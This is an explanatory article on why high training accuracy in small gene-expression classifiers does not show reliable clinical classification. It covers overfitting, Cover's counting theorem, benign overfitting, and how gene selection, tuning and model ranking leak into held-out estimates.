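# Why high training accuracy on small genomic datasets does not show reliable clinical classification

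## What does training accuracy measure in a gene-expression classifier?

A gene-expression classifier is a rule that uses measurements of gene activity in a patient's tissue or blood to return a diagnosis, such as one type of leukaemia rather than another. Researchers have built such classifiers since the late 1990s, mostly for cancer, to tell apart diseases that look alike under the microscope or to predict which patients will respond to a treatment. A typical study has thousands of measurements from each of a few dozen to a few hundred patients, and many studies report accuracy close to 100%. Such a figure can be calculated correctly and still be a poor guide to how the classifier will do on the next patient, depending largely on which patients the researchers used to calculate it.

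### Measuring gene activity

Nearly all the cells in a body carry the same genes, but different cells use different ones. To use a gene, a cell first copies it into messenger RNA. In expression studies, researchers measure that RNA and assume that a gene is in use if the cell contains its messenger RNA. HHMI's *Microarray Experiment Overview* states this assumption explicitly for students.

The microarray was the standard instrument for about two decades. *Microarray Technology*, a glossary entry from the US genome research institute (NHGRI), describes it as a chip with thousands to millions of known DNA or RNA fragments on its surface. A technician washes material from the patient's sample over the chip, molecules stick to the fragments that match their sequence, and a scanner reads how brightly each spot glows. In RNA-sequencing, the newer method, a machine reads millions of short stretches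 of sequence, typically 50 to 200 bases long. Software then matches each one to its place in the genome and counts the matches for each gene (*Respiratory viral infections and host responses; insights from genomics*). A microarray can detect only RNA that matches the fragments its makers included, while sequencing can in principle detect any RNA in the sample.

Gene-expression data form a table with one row for each of n patients and one column for each of p genes. Boulesteix, Strobl and colleagues (2008), in *Evaluating Microarray-based Classifiers*, put the usual range at 5,000 to 50,000 columns and 20 to 300 rows. By contrast, most statistical datasets have many more rows than columns.

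Small gene-expression datasets have far more genes than patients because a single chip measures every gene at once, while each additional patient requires another usable tissue sample, another chip and a diagnosis that doctors have made by other means. Dougherty (2001), in *Small sample issues for microarray-based classification*, found it ironic that the very large gene sets that make microarrays attractive also make repeated measurement so necessary. A study with 30 arrays measures thousands of genes, but each only 30 times.

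### Two much-used datasets

Two small cancer datasets turn up again and again in this literature.

Alon and colleagues produced the colon data in 1999 by measuring more than 6,500 genes in 40 samples of colon tumour and 22 of normal colon. They kept the 2,000 genes with the highest minimum reading across all the samples, without using the diagnoses. The resulting table has 62 rows, one per sample, and 2,000 columns. Do, McLachlan and colleagues (2007), in *Application of Gene Shaving and Mixture Models to Cluster Microarray Gene Expression*, trace the samples to 40 patients, 22 of whom supplied both a tumour sample and a normal one, and note that the laboratory changed how it extracted RNA after the first 11 patients. Some of the labels may also be wrong. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, list six samples,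 three tumour and three normal, whose class is in doubt. Bioconductor's *colonCA* (2025) still packages the data for testing methods.

The leukaemia data come from *Molecular Classification of Cancer*, which Golub, Slonim and colleagues published in *Science* in October 1999. They wanted to distinguish acute lymphoblastic leukaemia (ALL) from acute myeloid leukaemia (AML). The two need different chemotherapy, and a patient on the wrong regimen has a much lower chance of cure. The team started with 38 bone marrow samples, 27 of ALL and 11 of AML, then added 34 independent samples that were more varied. Some of these came from blood instead of marrow, some from children with AML, and some from laboratories that prepared their samples differently.

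Later authors often pool the two groups into one table of 72 patients (47 with ALL and 25 with AML) and 7,129 genes. Golub and colleagues give the number of genes as 6,817. The table has more columns because each one is a probe set, a group of fragments on the chip, and some genes have more than one probe set. Most papers still call each column a gene.

The leukaemias ALL and AML are unusually easy to tell apart by gene expression. Golub and colleagues found roughly 1,100 genes whose expression correlated with the difference more strongly than chance would explain. A method that classifies these samples accurately may therefore still do poorly on harder problems.

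### From table to prediction

The classifier that Golub and colleagues built is simple enough to follow by hand. They began by choosing genes. For each gene they took the logarithm of its readings and computed a score from the mean and the standard deviation in each class:

score = (mean in ALL − mean in AML) / (standard deviation in ALL + standard deviation in AML)

A gene scores far from zero when its expression differs greatly between the two classes and varies little within each. The team kept 50 genes, the 25 with the highest scores (more active in ALL) and the 25 with the lowest (more active in AML).

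Each gene's weight, a, is its score, and its midpoint, b, is halfway between its average in ALL and its average in AML. For a new patient whose reading for that gene is x, on the scale of the training data, the gene contributes a(x − b) to the decision. A positive result counts towards ALL and a negative one towards AML, and a gene that separates the classes well counts for more.

In the last step, the program adds up the contributions on each side and computes what Golub and colleagues call the prediction strength, which is the winning total minus the losing total, divided by the sum of the two. It assigns a label only if the prediction strength passes a cut-off, which the team set at 0.3. If the totals are 12 for ALL and 4 for AML, the prediction strength is 8/16, or 0.5, and the program labels the patient ALL. If the totals are 9 and 6, the prediction strength is 3/15, or 0.2, and the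 program labels the patient uncertain.

The team described its choice of 50 genes as somewhat arbitrary, and any number from 10 to 200 worked equally well on these data. Other classifiers combine the genes differently. Some draw a boundary through all p dimensions at once, and others take the majority vote of many small decision trees. All of them derive their rule from the labelled patients. In the leukaemia example, the list of genes, the weights and the midpoints all came from the 38 initial samples.

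### Training accuracy and true error

Training accuracy is the share of those same 38 samples that the finished rule classifies correctly when the researchers run them back through it. Statisticians also call it apparent or resubstitution accuracy, and Boulesteix and colleagues describe it as statistically by far the worst way to evaluate a classifier.

The nearest-neighbour rule is crude, but people do use it. It gives each patient the diagnosis of the training patient with the most similar gene readings. When the rule is applied to the training patients, each patient's closest match is their own record, so training accuracy is 100% unless two patients have identical readings. It would still be 100% if the genes had nothing to do with the disease, or if someone had assigned the diagnoses by tossing a coin.

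Doctors care about a different quantity, the true error, which Dougherty defines as the probability that the classifier mislabels a new patient drawn from the whole population. Researchers have to estimate the true error because they don't have data on the whole population. The classifier's error rate on its own training patients tends to underestimate it, sometimes severely when the sample is small.

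Training accuracy exceeds accuracy on new patients because of overfitting. Any set of 38 patients has chance patterns, such as a gene that is highly expressed in most of the AML cases for reasons unrelated to leukaemia. A flexible rule uses these patterns along with the biology, and they do not recur in new patients. Ambroise and McLachlan point out that adding more and more genes to a rule lowers its error on the training samples but eventually raises its error on other samples.

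Unlike training accuracy, a held-out test measures how well the classifier does on patients who had no part in building it. Researchers set some patients aside at the start, build the classifier on the rest, and count errors only among those they set aside. This gives a fairer estimate of accuracy on new patients, but it leaves fewer samples to learn from. With only 62 samples in total, that probably makes the classifier a little worse.

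Cross-validation uses the same patients for both training and testing. Researchers divide the samples into groups of about equal size, for example ten. They build a classifier on nine of the groups, test it on the tenth, and repeat until each group has been the test group once. Every sample thus gets a prediction from a rule that did not train on it, and the overall error rate is the share of wrong predictions. In leave-one-out cross-validation, each group is a single sample. Reports tend not to mention that cross-validation estimates the final classifier's performance by averaging the results of slightly different classifiers, one per group and each built on slightly less data, without testing the final classifier itself.

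Golub and colleagues used both cross-validation and an independent test. For cross-validation, they left out one of the 38 samples at a time and rebuilt the classifier from the other 37, including the choice of the 50 genes. The resulting classifiers labelled 36 samples correctly and left two as uncertain. The team then built a final classifier from all 38 samples and tested it on 34 independent ones. It labelled 29 confidently, all correctly. The reported accuracy of 100% applies only to those 29, and a hospital would also want to know about the five patients who got no answer.

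These results are much stronger evidence than a perfect score on the training samples would have been, but they apply to only one question about one disease. The same team tried the approach on 15 adults with AML, to see whether gene expression could separate the eight whose chemotherapy had failed from the seven who had stayed in remission. The classifiers were not highly accurate in cross-validation, and the team reported no evidence of a strong signature, which it said the small sample might explain. A nearest-neighbour rule trained and tested on those same 15 patients would still have scored 100%.

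### Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC

Accuracy can be misleading even when measured on new patients. A classifier that ignores the genes and labels every colon sample a tumour is right for 40 of 62 samples, or 65% of the time. Labelling every leukaemia sample ALL also gives 65% accuracy. Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, although in medicine their consequences are rarely equal. If a test wrongly marks a patient as unlikely to respond to a drug, the patient may go without a treatment that works. If it wrongly marks a patient as likely to respond, the treatment brings side effects and expense without benefit.

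For this reason medical papers usually separate the two kinds of error. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, work through an example with real counts. The model in question, ADNEX, estimates before surgery how likely it is that a woman's ovarian tumour is malignant. It is not a gene-expression test, but the arithmetic is the same. Its developers fitted it to 5,909 patients, and a later study tried it on 894 others. With a cut-off of 10%, so that any woman with an estimated probability of at least 10% counts as high risk, the results were:

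| | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Model gives high risk | 414 | 164 |
| Model gives low risk | 20 | 296 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test detects, here 414 of 434, or 95%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears, here 296 of 460, or 64%. Accuracy is 710 of 894, or 79%, which looks mediocre and doesn't show that the model missed only 20 cancers. Sensitivity is high because the cut-off is low, which reflects a judgement that up to nine unnecessary major operations are acceptable for each one that a patient needs. A higher cut-off would spare more women with benign tumours from surgery but miss more cancers.

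Sensitivity and specificity both change with the cut-off, so researchers also want a measure that does not depend on it. They usually use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity at every possible cut-off. The area under it is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it. A model that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that ranks every such pair correctly has an AUROC of 1. ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91 in these 894 women.

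All of these measures, including sensitivity and AUROC, overstate a classifier's performance when computed on the training patients, just as training accuracy does.

### What "97% accurate" can mean

A classifier with 97% accuracy on either of the two classic datasets misclassifies two samples, getting 60 of 62 colon samples or 70 of 72 leukaemia samples right. Readers can interpret the 97% figure as any of three claims.

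If the researchers counted correctly, a training accuracy of 97% establishes the most modest claim about the classifier, that its rule fits the patients it was trained on.

A rule that can draw on thousands of genes can match chance patterns in the training sample that new patients will not share. High training accuracy therefore does not show that the rule will classify new patients about as well.

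High training accuracy also does not show that a doctor can act on the probabilities a classifier reports. If those probabilities were reliable, about 95 in 100 patients given a 95% probability of AML would have it. Accuracy records only which side of the cut-off each patient lands on, so the labels can be correct even when the probabilities are far too high or too low. The AUROC does not detect this error either. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged, though even a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below the cut-off for major surgery.

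## Why can thousands of genes fit a few hundred patients perfectly when there is nothing to learn?

A linear rule, one of the simplest classifiers, multiplies each gene reading by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a cut-off. With about as many genes as patients, it can reproduce any list of diagnoses without error, even one generated by coin tosses.

### Why enough genes fit any labels

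For a patient with gene readings x₁ to xₚ, the rule computes

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₚxₚ + b

where the w's are the weights and b is a constant called the intercept. A positive score means tumour and a negative one means normal tissue. To fit the rule, a program has to choose p + 1 numbers.

Suppose tumour is coded as +1 and normal as −1, and each training patient's score must equal their label exactly. With n patients, this gives n linear equations in p + 1 unknowns, which are the weights for the p genes and an intercept. Independent linear equations always have a solution when there are at least as many unknowns as equations, so if these equations are independent, a perfect fit exists whenever p is at least n − 1. The diagnoses appear only on the right-hand side of the equations, so shuffling them changes the weights, but a solution still exists.

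With two genes, each patient can be plotted as a point on a flat sheet of paper. A straight line can separate three patients by diagnosis, whichever of two diagnoses each one has, unless the three points lie on one line. It can't always separate four. If they sit at the corners of a square and only opposite corners share a diagnosis, no straight line works.

The proviso about points lying on one line matters in higher dimensions too. Mathematicians say that points without such alignments are in general position. Noisy gene readings on a continuous scale nearly always meet this condition, and the main exception is a duplicated record.

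So 61 of the 2,000 genes are enough to fit any labelling of the 62 colon samples, and 37 genes are enough for the 38 leukaemia training samples. Golub and colleagues used 50 genes, but their rule had much less freedom than that number suggests, because a formula set each gene's weight independently of the other genes. A program that chose all 50 weights together could have fitted any set of diagnoses.

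### Cover's formula

Perfect fits become common well before p reaches n − 1. Thomas Cover published the exact count in 1965. Cover and Efron trace the underlying geometry to Steiner, who proved the two- and three-dimensional cases in 1826.

The derivation that Orhan (2014) gives in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* adds one patient at a time. Let C(N, d) be the number of ways a linear rule with d free numbers can split N patients into two labelled groups. Now a new patient arrives. For some of the existing splits, the boundary can pass exactly through the new point, and a tiny nudge then puts that patient on either side, so one split becomes two. Every other split remains a single split. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one free number, so there are C(N, d − 1) splits of the kind that double. Hence

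C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1)

Applying this repeatedly, and dividing by the 2^N possible labellings, gives the share that a linear rule can fit without error:

share = 2^(1−N) × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d−1)]

C(N−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from N − 1. With an intercept, d is p + 1, so for four patients and two genes d is 3 and the share is (1 + 3 + 3)/8, or 14 of the 16 labellings. The two labellings that fail in the square example are the diagonal pattern and its reverse.

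The formula also gives the probability of at most d − 1 heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. With 200 patients and 99 genes, that means at most 99 heads in 199 tosses, which by symmetry is exactly one half. The share changes quickly on either side of that point:

| Genes, for 200 patients | Share of coin-flip labellings fitted perfectly |
|---|---|
| 80 | 0.3% |
| 90 | 10% |
| 99 | 50% |
| 110 | 94% |
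| 120 | 99.9% |
| 199 or more | 100% |

In large samples the switch comes at half as many genes as patients. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, extended this result to labels that do depend on the measurements, assuming normally distributed data. Real signal lowers the threshold, as one would expect, but so do unequal classes. If 90% of patients belong to one class and the genes carry no information, the threshold falls to 0.255 genes per patient. In a study of 20 cases and 180 controls, about 51 irrelevant genes would do. (Logistic regression, the method they study, then has no finite best-fitting weights, and its probabilities run towards 0 and 1.)

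All these figures assume that the genes were chosen in advance. Searching for good genes makes perfect fits much easier to find. By Cover's formula, four pre-chosen genes can separate only about 1 in 1.8 million coin-flip labellings of 38 patients, so a perfect fit with those four would be impressive. But the 7,129 columns of the leukaemia table contain about 108 trillion different sets of four, and on average about 58 million of them will separate a random labelling perfectly. Dougherty warned in 2001 that a small study can produce thousands of gene sets whose estimated error is zero, and that it would be wrong to conclude that they all predict well.

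### Convincing genes that mean nothing

Single genes can also look convincing by chance. A gene unrelated to the disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching a p-value of 0.001 or lower, so among 20,000 such genes, an average of 20 will reach it. Because genes vary together, these false hits tend to come in groups, which can make them look like a biological pathway.

The best of these genes will look better still. In *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (2015), Fan, Shao and Zhou worked out how large chance correlations become. For p weakly related genes and n patients, the largest is roughly

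√((2 ln p − ln ln p) / n)

With 20,000 genes and 100 patients, the largest chance correlation between a gene and the diagnosis is about 0.4. In a study with equal groups, a gene with that correlation differs between cases and controls by almost 0.9 standard deviations and, tested alone, has a p-value of about 0.00004. A researcher who had measured only that gene would have good reason to believe the association was real. Cutting the number of genes to 2,000 lowers the largest chance correlation only to about 0.36. Adding patients helps more, but with 20,000 genes it takes 400 patients to halve the correlation to 0.2.

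Combining genes makes the problem worse. Fan and colleagues took expression data from 90 people and tried to predict the activity of one gene, CHRNA6, from 47,292 other probes. A standard method, the lasso, kept 25 probes, and a rule refitted to those 25 had a correlation of 0.92 with the true values. But they estimated that the best 25 probes would typically reach a correlation of 0.995 with pure noise. The fit beat chance only after they cut the list to three probes, where its correlation was 0.70 against a chance benchmark of 0.69 for that number.

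The benchmark is harsh because it assumes a search for the best possible set of variables, which the lasso does not carry out. Failing it does not prove that there is no signal. Fan and colleagues also simulated data in which four of 400 variables mattered. With 100 observations, the fit failed to beat chance in 40% to 70% of the datasets, depending on how strongly the variables overlapped. With 160 observations, it failed in 2.5% to 20%.

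In *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, Varma and Simon (2006) tested such classifiers on artificial data. Each simulated study had 40 patients, 20 in each class, and 6,000 genes with the same distribution in both classes. They note that at this size, a classifier usually makes no errors on its own training samples. Their tuned classifiers did no better than chance on 20,000 new samples per study. Choosing genes before setting test patients aside can hide this failure, because the chosen genes then fit the test patients by chance too.

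### What penalties and early stopping change

Statisticians have long had ways to restrain a flexible rule. The commonest is to add a penalty for large weights, so that the program minimises

error on the training patients + λ × penalty

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. In ridge regression the penalty is the sum of the squared weights, which keeps every gene but shrinks its influence. The lasso uses the sum of the absolute weights, which sets most of them to exactly zero and so selects genes as it fits. If several genes carry the same information, the lasso tends to keep one of them rather arbitrarily. The elastic net mixes the two penalties and tends to keep such genes together. Early stopping has a similar effect to ridge: the program improves the weights in small steps from zero and halts before it has fitted every detail.

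These methods can improve prediction a great deal. Dougherty explains why by splitting a classifier's expected error into three parts: the error that no rule could avoid, the error added by restricting the rule, and the error added by learning it from a limited sample. A restriction raises the second part and lowers the third. With few patients the reduction is often larger than the increase, but with many patients it may not be.

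Training accuracy is untrustworthy even with a penalty. In random data with far more genes than patients, the patients' readings are nearly at right angles to one another. If they were exactly at right angles, ridge regression would shrink each training patient's score toward zero, say from +1 to +0.3 or from −1 to −0.3, without changing its sign. The rule would therefore still classify every training patient correctly, however strong the penalty and whatever the labels.

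A penalty also can't separate a relevant gene from an irrelevant one that happens to track the diagnosis equally closely in these 100 patients, because the data contain nothing to distinguish them. Researchers must also choose λ, or when to stop, and usually do so with the same few patients. Fan and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation to choose λ for the lasso in one simulated dataset of 160 observations. The lasso kept all four variables that mattered and 31 that didn't. More patients would help, but *Information FOMO* points out that the sample size is nearly always fixed and often too small to study the effect of sample size properly.

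*Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) describes problems with many variables and moderate signal in which the best value of the ridge penalty λ is zero or even negative. This contradicts the traditional view of overfitting.

### When a perfect fit still predicts well

Deep neural networks often fit their training data perfectly, including wrong labels, and still predict well. This casts doubt on the traditional view that a rule which fits noisy training data exactly will predict badly, and it is a serious objection to dismissing classifiers for their perfect training scores.

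Part of the explanation is double descent, a pattern in which a model's error on new data first falls as the model gains parameters, then rises to a peak around the point where it can just fit the training data, and then falls again. At the peak, essentially one rule fits the training data exactly, and it may need very large weights to fit the noise. With many more parameters, countless rules fit exactly, and common algorithms find one with small weights, which predicts new data better.

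*On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) reports the pattern in genetic data. The task was to predict grain length in 332 rice plants from 1,867 DNA markers, and test error was lowest when the model had more parameters than there were plants. This was a favourable case because the markers came from a chromosome with a gene already known to affect grain length.

Comesaña Cimadevila (2025), in *Evaluating Double Descent in Machine Learning*, predicted drug resistance from 500 tuberculosis genomes using decision trees. Enlarging a single tree from 20 to 500 leaves raised its test error from 0.107 to 0.194. Test error fell again only when the study then averaged many trees, so the improvement came from averaging and not from the perfect fit. This is weak evidence about tables with more columns than rows, because the data matrix has 765,413 rows and four columns, apparently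 with one row for each variant in each genome.

A perfect fit to noisy labels that does little harm to prediction is called benign overfitting. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, found exact conditions for it. They studied the rule that fits every training value with the smallest possible weights. Their answer depends on how the variation in the measurements is spread over independent directions, each a particular combination of genes. Suppose that k directions have large variance and the rest have small variance. The effective number of weak directions is

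R = (sum of their variances)² / (sum of their squared variances)

This equals the actual number if the variances are all the same, and falls towards 1 if one of them dominates. Up to a constant factor, noise in the labels adds k/n + n/R to the prediction error. The added error is small if there are far fewer strong directions than patients and far more weak ones. The rule still fits the noise, but spreads it over so many weak directions that it hardly affects the prediction for a new patient.

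For example, with 100 patients, five strong directions and 20,000 equal weak ones, the sum is 0.05 + 0.005, or 0.055. If the genes moved together so much that the effective number of weak directions was only 150, the sum would be about 0.72. The total variance divided by the largest single variance must also be small compared with the number of patients, or the rule shrinks the real signal too much. With 100 patients and 20,000 equal weak directions, the strongest direction would therefore need far more than 200 times the variance of a weak one.

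Similar results hold for classification. *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* (Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik, 2025) studies the maximum-margin rule, which puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training patients. It proves that benign overfitting occurs more widely than earlier work had shown, but the noise in different patients' readings must still be nearly at right angles, which requires many directions of roughly similar variance. In the paper's simplest case, with weak assumptions about the noise, the guarantee requires the number of genes to exceed a constant times the square of the number of patients. For 200 patients, that is 40,000 genes times the constant, all varying independently. This condition is sufficient, and fewer genes may be enough under stronger assumptions about the noise.

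### Do gene-expression data meet the conditions?

Genomic datasets meet some of the conditions for benign overfitting, in which a model fits noisy training data perfectly and still predicts new data well. They have far more genes than patients, and measurement noise gives each gene some variation of its own. Bartlett and colleagues show that a little independent noise in every variable can make overfitting benign even when the underlying variation is concentrated in a few directions, provided the total variance of that noise is small compared with the sample size.

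Other features of the data, however, can make a perfect fit predict poorly. Genes work in groups, so measurements of 20,000 genes vary in far fewer than 20,000 independent directions. The largest differences between samples may come from the mix of cell types or the laboratory's methods. The disease may then appear only in weaker directions, where a small-weights rule recovers it poorly. Doubtful diagnoses, like those in the colon data, can also make predictions worse. In simulations, *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* found that very large models did better than smaller ones when labels were clean and worse when they were noisy.

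The theory also depends on details that a clinical researcher could easily overlook. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* (2025) shows that adding an intercept can make the conditions for benign overfitting stricter, depending on how the variables vary together. According to *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026), results for normally distributed data can fail for other data, even for the rule that fits exactly with the smallest sum of absolute weights, a close relative of the lasso.

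Researchers also can't directly check the conditions for benign overfitting in a small study. Readings from 100 patients vary in at most 99 directions, however many genes are measured. Benign overfitting depends on thousands of weak directions, and the data can't reveal most of them, so researchers have to assume they exist.

Even where the conditions hold, an exact fit may waste data. Ranade and Sahai (2026), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, studied an artificial problem with 50,000 uninformative directions and one informative direction with 100 times the variance of any of the others. With 500 training samples, the exact fit had about a quarter of the error of always predicting zero. The best linear rule needed only about 15 samples to do as well. That rule's scores overshot the training labels, so it fitted the training data badly as measured by squared error, the usual measure.

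A perfect fit does not prove that a classifier is useless. *Evaluation of gene importance in microarray data based upon probability of selection* describes a leukaemia classifier that used four genes and labelled all 38 training samples correctly. It then labelled 33 of 34 separate test samples correctly (97%). Millions of other sets of four genes could have matched random labels just as perfectly in training, but would have done no better than guessing on new patients.

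A linear rule with at least n − 1 genes can fit n training patients perfectly whether or not the genes predict the disease, so perfect training accuracy is not evidence either way. *Overfitting in prediction models* (Subramanian and Simon, 2013) therefore calls for accuracy figures from a separate test set, or from cross-validation that repeats every step of building the classifier, for studies with few patients and many candidate genes.

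## How can a test on held-out patients still come out too high?

A held-out test gives a fair estimate of accuracy only if the test patients had no influence on the classifier. Leakage occurs when information about them is used to build it. This easily happens by accident, because an analyst makes many small decisions before the final training step, and any of them may use data from all the patients. The classifier is then partly fitted to the test patients, and its accuracy on them rises towards its training accuracy.

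### Choosing genes before splitting

The best-known leak occurs when a researcher shortens the list of genes, which is reasonable, but uses all the patients to do it. The researcher keeps the genes that differ most between the two diagnoses, and only then splits the patients or starts cross-validation. The test patients' diagnoses have therefore helped to choose the genes, although the test looks valid because those patients play no part in setting the weights.

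Suppose a study has 40 patients, 20 with a disease and 20 without, and measures 20,000 genes unrelated to the disease. In units of each gene's standard deviation, the difference between the two groups' averages has a standard error of √(1/20 + 1/20), or 0.32. With 20,000 genes, the 50 largest differences will be at least three standard errors, or about 1 standard deviation, purely by chance.

A single score can add up the 50 genes, reversing the sign of those that are lower in the disease. The differences between the groups then add up to about 50. The random variation partly cancels, and if the genes are independent, the standard deviation of the sum is √50, or about 7. The groups therefore lie about 7 standard deviations apart. With a cut-off halfway between them, the score misclassifies roughly one patient in 4,000.

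Holding out patients after choosing the genes hardly helps. If the researcher holds out ten of the 40 and recalculates the weights from the other 30, the two classes among the ten still differ by about 1 standard deviation per gene on average, because the researcher used those ten patients when choosing the genes. The test accuracy is close to 100%. In new patients, the same genes show no average difference between the classes, and the score is right half the time. If the researcher had chosen the genes from the 30 training patients alone, the test on the other ten would have shown this.

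Real genes are correlated, which reduces the effect. If the 50 chosen genes had an average correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of their sum would be about 17, the groups would be about 3 standard deviations apart, and the apparent accuracy would be about 93%.

Simon, Radmacher and colleagues (2003), in *Pitfalls in the Use of DNA Microarray Data*, brought this problem to the attention of cancer researchers. In their simulation, also described in *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* (Simon, 2003), each dataset had 20 artificial patients with 6,000 genes each, all drawn from the same distribution. They arbitrarily assigned ten patients to each class, so an unbiased test should find about ten errors. When they counted errors on the training patients, 98.2% of the simulated datasets had none. When they chose the genes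 from all 20 patients and then ran leave-one-out cross-validation, 90.2% still had none. When they instead chose the genes again each time they left a patient out, the median rose to 11 errors, ranging from 0 to 20.

In real data the inflation is usually smaller, because some of the genes do carry information. Ambroise and McLachlan measured it on the colon and leukaemia datasets with Fisher's rule, a classical linear classifier. They added genes one at a time, choosing whichever most reduced the leave-one-out error. With three genes, that error was 6.5% for the colon samples and zero for the leukaemia samples. When they repeated the whole search inside each fold of a ten-fold cross-validation, the error was about 15% for colon and 5% for leukaemia. Even these error rates are probably slightly too low, because they had first used all the diagnoses to cut each dataset to 400 genes.

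Averaging results over many test sets doesn't remove the bias that comes from using the test patients' data to choose genes. Ambroise and McLachlan discuss an earlier study by Xiong and colleagues, who split the samples into training and test sets 200 times and averaged the results. Xiong's team had chosen the genes from all the samples beforehand, so all 200 test sets contained patients who had influenced the choice.

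Simon discusses a breast cancer study in which the leak affected a figure that doctors might have relied on. The researchers wanted to predict which patients would develop metastases within five years. Their classifier misclassified 12 of the 44 patients who stayed free of disease (27%) with incomplete cross-validation, and 18 (41%) with full cross-validation. They reported both figures, but the higher one only in supplementary material on a website.

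Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026) give the largest recent example in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*. They used blood samples from 59 people, 40 with Parkinson's disease and 19 without, each measured on 22,277 probes. They ranked the probes by t-statistic (the difference between the group averages divided by its standard error), kept the top 50, and trained an elastic net. With the same folds and model, the cross-validated AUROC was 0.998 when they ranked the probes on all 59 people and 0.711 when they ranked them inside each training fold.

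The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from 0.096 to 0.477, so its size is uncertain. A random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, showed a similar drop, from 0.963 to 0.747. Some signal remains in both cases, though part of it may reflect how the study recruited its patients.

### Filters that ignore the diagnosis

Before splitting the data, many analysts discard genes by a rule that ignores the diagnoses, such as keeping the 1,000 genes that vary most. The 2,000 genes in the colon table were selected by such a filter. It's less obvious that this does any harm.

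Datta and Miranda Soberanis found no inflation in the Parkinson's results when they picked the most variable probes using all the samples, including the held-out ones. With the 50 most variable probes, the elastic net had an AUROC of 0.502 when they filtered on all the samples and 0.518 when they filtered inside the folds. With 1,000 probes, the figures were 0.485 and 0.483. They conclude that leakage in this kind of data comes from letting the diagnoses influence which probes are selected.

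In all four cases, however, the classifier did no better than guessing. At 1,000 probes the penalty had shrunk every weight to zero, so a leak could not have raised the score. A random forest would have made a better test, as it reached 0.844 with 1,000 probes filtered inside the folds, but the paper reports the comparison only for the elastic net. The result is therefore weak evidence that such filters are safe.

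*Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) describes work by Moscovich and Rosset, who showed in theory and in experiments that variance filtering, rescaling and merging rare categories can all bias cross-validation. A variance filter run on all patients, including the held-out ones, favours genes that happen to vary a lot in those patients and will tend to vary less in new ones. The bias can make estimated performance too high or too low, depending on the data and the rest of the analysis.

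Putting all variables on a common scale before splitting the data seems to raise test scores very little in ordinary tables. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) tried nine kinds of preprocessing on the full data, including scaling, and none raised the average AUROC by more than about 0.001. Roth explains this by a bias that grows with the ratio of columns to rows. The median dataset in that study had 18 columns and 1,901 rows, a ratio of about 0.01, but the Parkinson's blood data have a ratio of 378, so the explanation gives no reason to expect an equally small bias in gene expression data. Unsupervised filtering is probably a minor problem compared with choosing genes by diagnosis, but moving it inside the folds takes almost no extra work.

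### Tuning and reporting the best result

Most classifiers have settings, such as the size of a penalty or the number of genes. A researcher may try 20 values of a setting, calculate the cross-validated error for each, choose the value with the lowest error, and report that error as the classifier's error rate. Each estimate is partly luck, so the lowest tends to be below the error the classifier would have on new patients.

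Varma and Simon give a simple calculation. Suppose K settings are equally good, and each estimate is as likely to fall below the true error as above it. If the estimates are independent, the chance that the lowest one falls below the true error is

1 − (1/2)^K

For ten settings, this chance would be 99.9% if the estimates were independent. They come from the same patients, so the real chance is lower, but the bias still makes the classifier look better than it is.

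They measured the bias on their signal-free datasets of 40 patients and 6,000 genes, where every classifier has a true error of 50%. One of their methods, shrunken centroids, pulls the average profiles of the classes towards each other, so that weakly differing genes drop out, and then compares each patient with those profiles. With the setting that gave the lowest cross-validated error, that error averaged 37.8% and was below 30% in 18.5% of the datasets.

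Varma and Simon's other method, a support vector machine, is a relative of the maximum-margin rule, and its error averaged 41.7%. They report in their abstract that 38% of datasets had an error below 30%, but their results table lists 22.2%, which fits the average better. They had chosen the genes correctly, without the left-out patient, so tuning alone produced this bias.

Choosing between whole methods has the same effect. In *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* (2009), Boulesteix and Strobl compared 124 variants of ten standard classifiers. The variants differed in their settings, the number of genes and the statistic used to rank the genes. Boulesteix and Strobl shuffled the diagnoses 20 times in both the colon data and a prostate dataset of 102 samples, and ran every variant on each shuffle with gene selection inside the folds. The median error across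 all variants was 43% for colon and 52% for prostate. The median error of the best variant was 31% for colon and 41% for prostate.

The colon figure is less dramatic than it looks because labelling every colon sample a tumour already gives an error of about 35%. Compared with that rule, which ignores the genes, the search lowered the error by only about four percentage points. In the prostate data, where the classes are nearly equal, it lowered the error by about eight points.

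Boulesteix and Strobl also ran the search on the true diagnoses while discarding up to 40% of the samples. The lowest error stayed at about 12% to 13% for colon and 5% to 6% for prostate. Each classifier gets worse with fewer patients, but the error estimates also vary more, so the lowest of the 124 estimates can fall further below the true error by chance. In these datasets the two effects roughly cancelled. Small studies can therefore look as accurate as larger ones if researchers publish only their best results.

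A score on held-out patients can still be too high if researchers use those same patients to choose the best model. Simson, Dutta and Bui (2026), in *MS-MLB*, classified blood samples from 99 people with multiple sclerosis and 45 healthy controls. To avoid leakage, they kept gene selection and tuning inside the training folds and held out 29 people. But they ranked eight models on those 29 people, and their headline AUROC of 0.989 is the highest of the eight scores. It came from gradient boosting, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The other seven models had AUROCs between 0.844 and 0.956.

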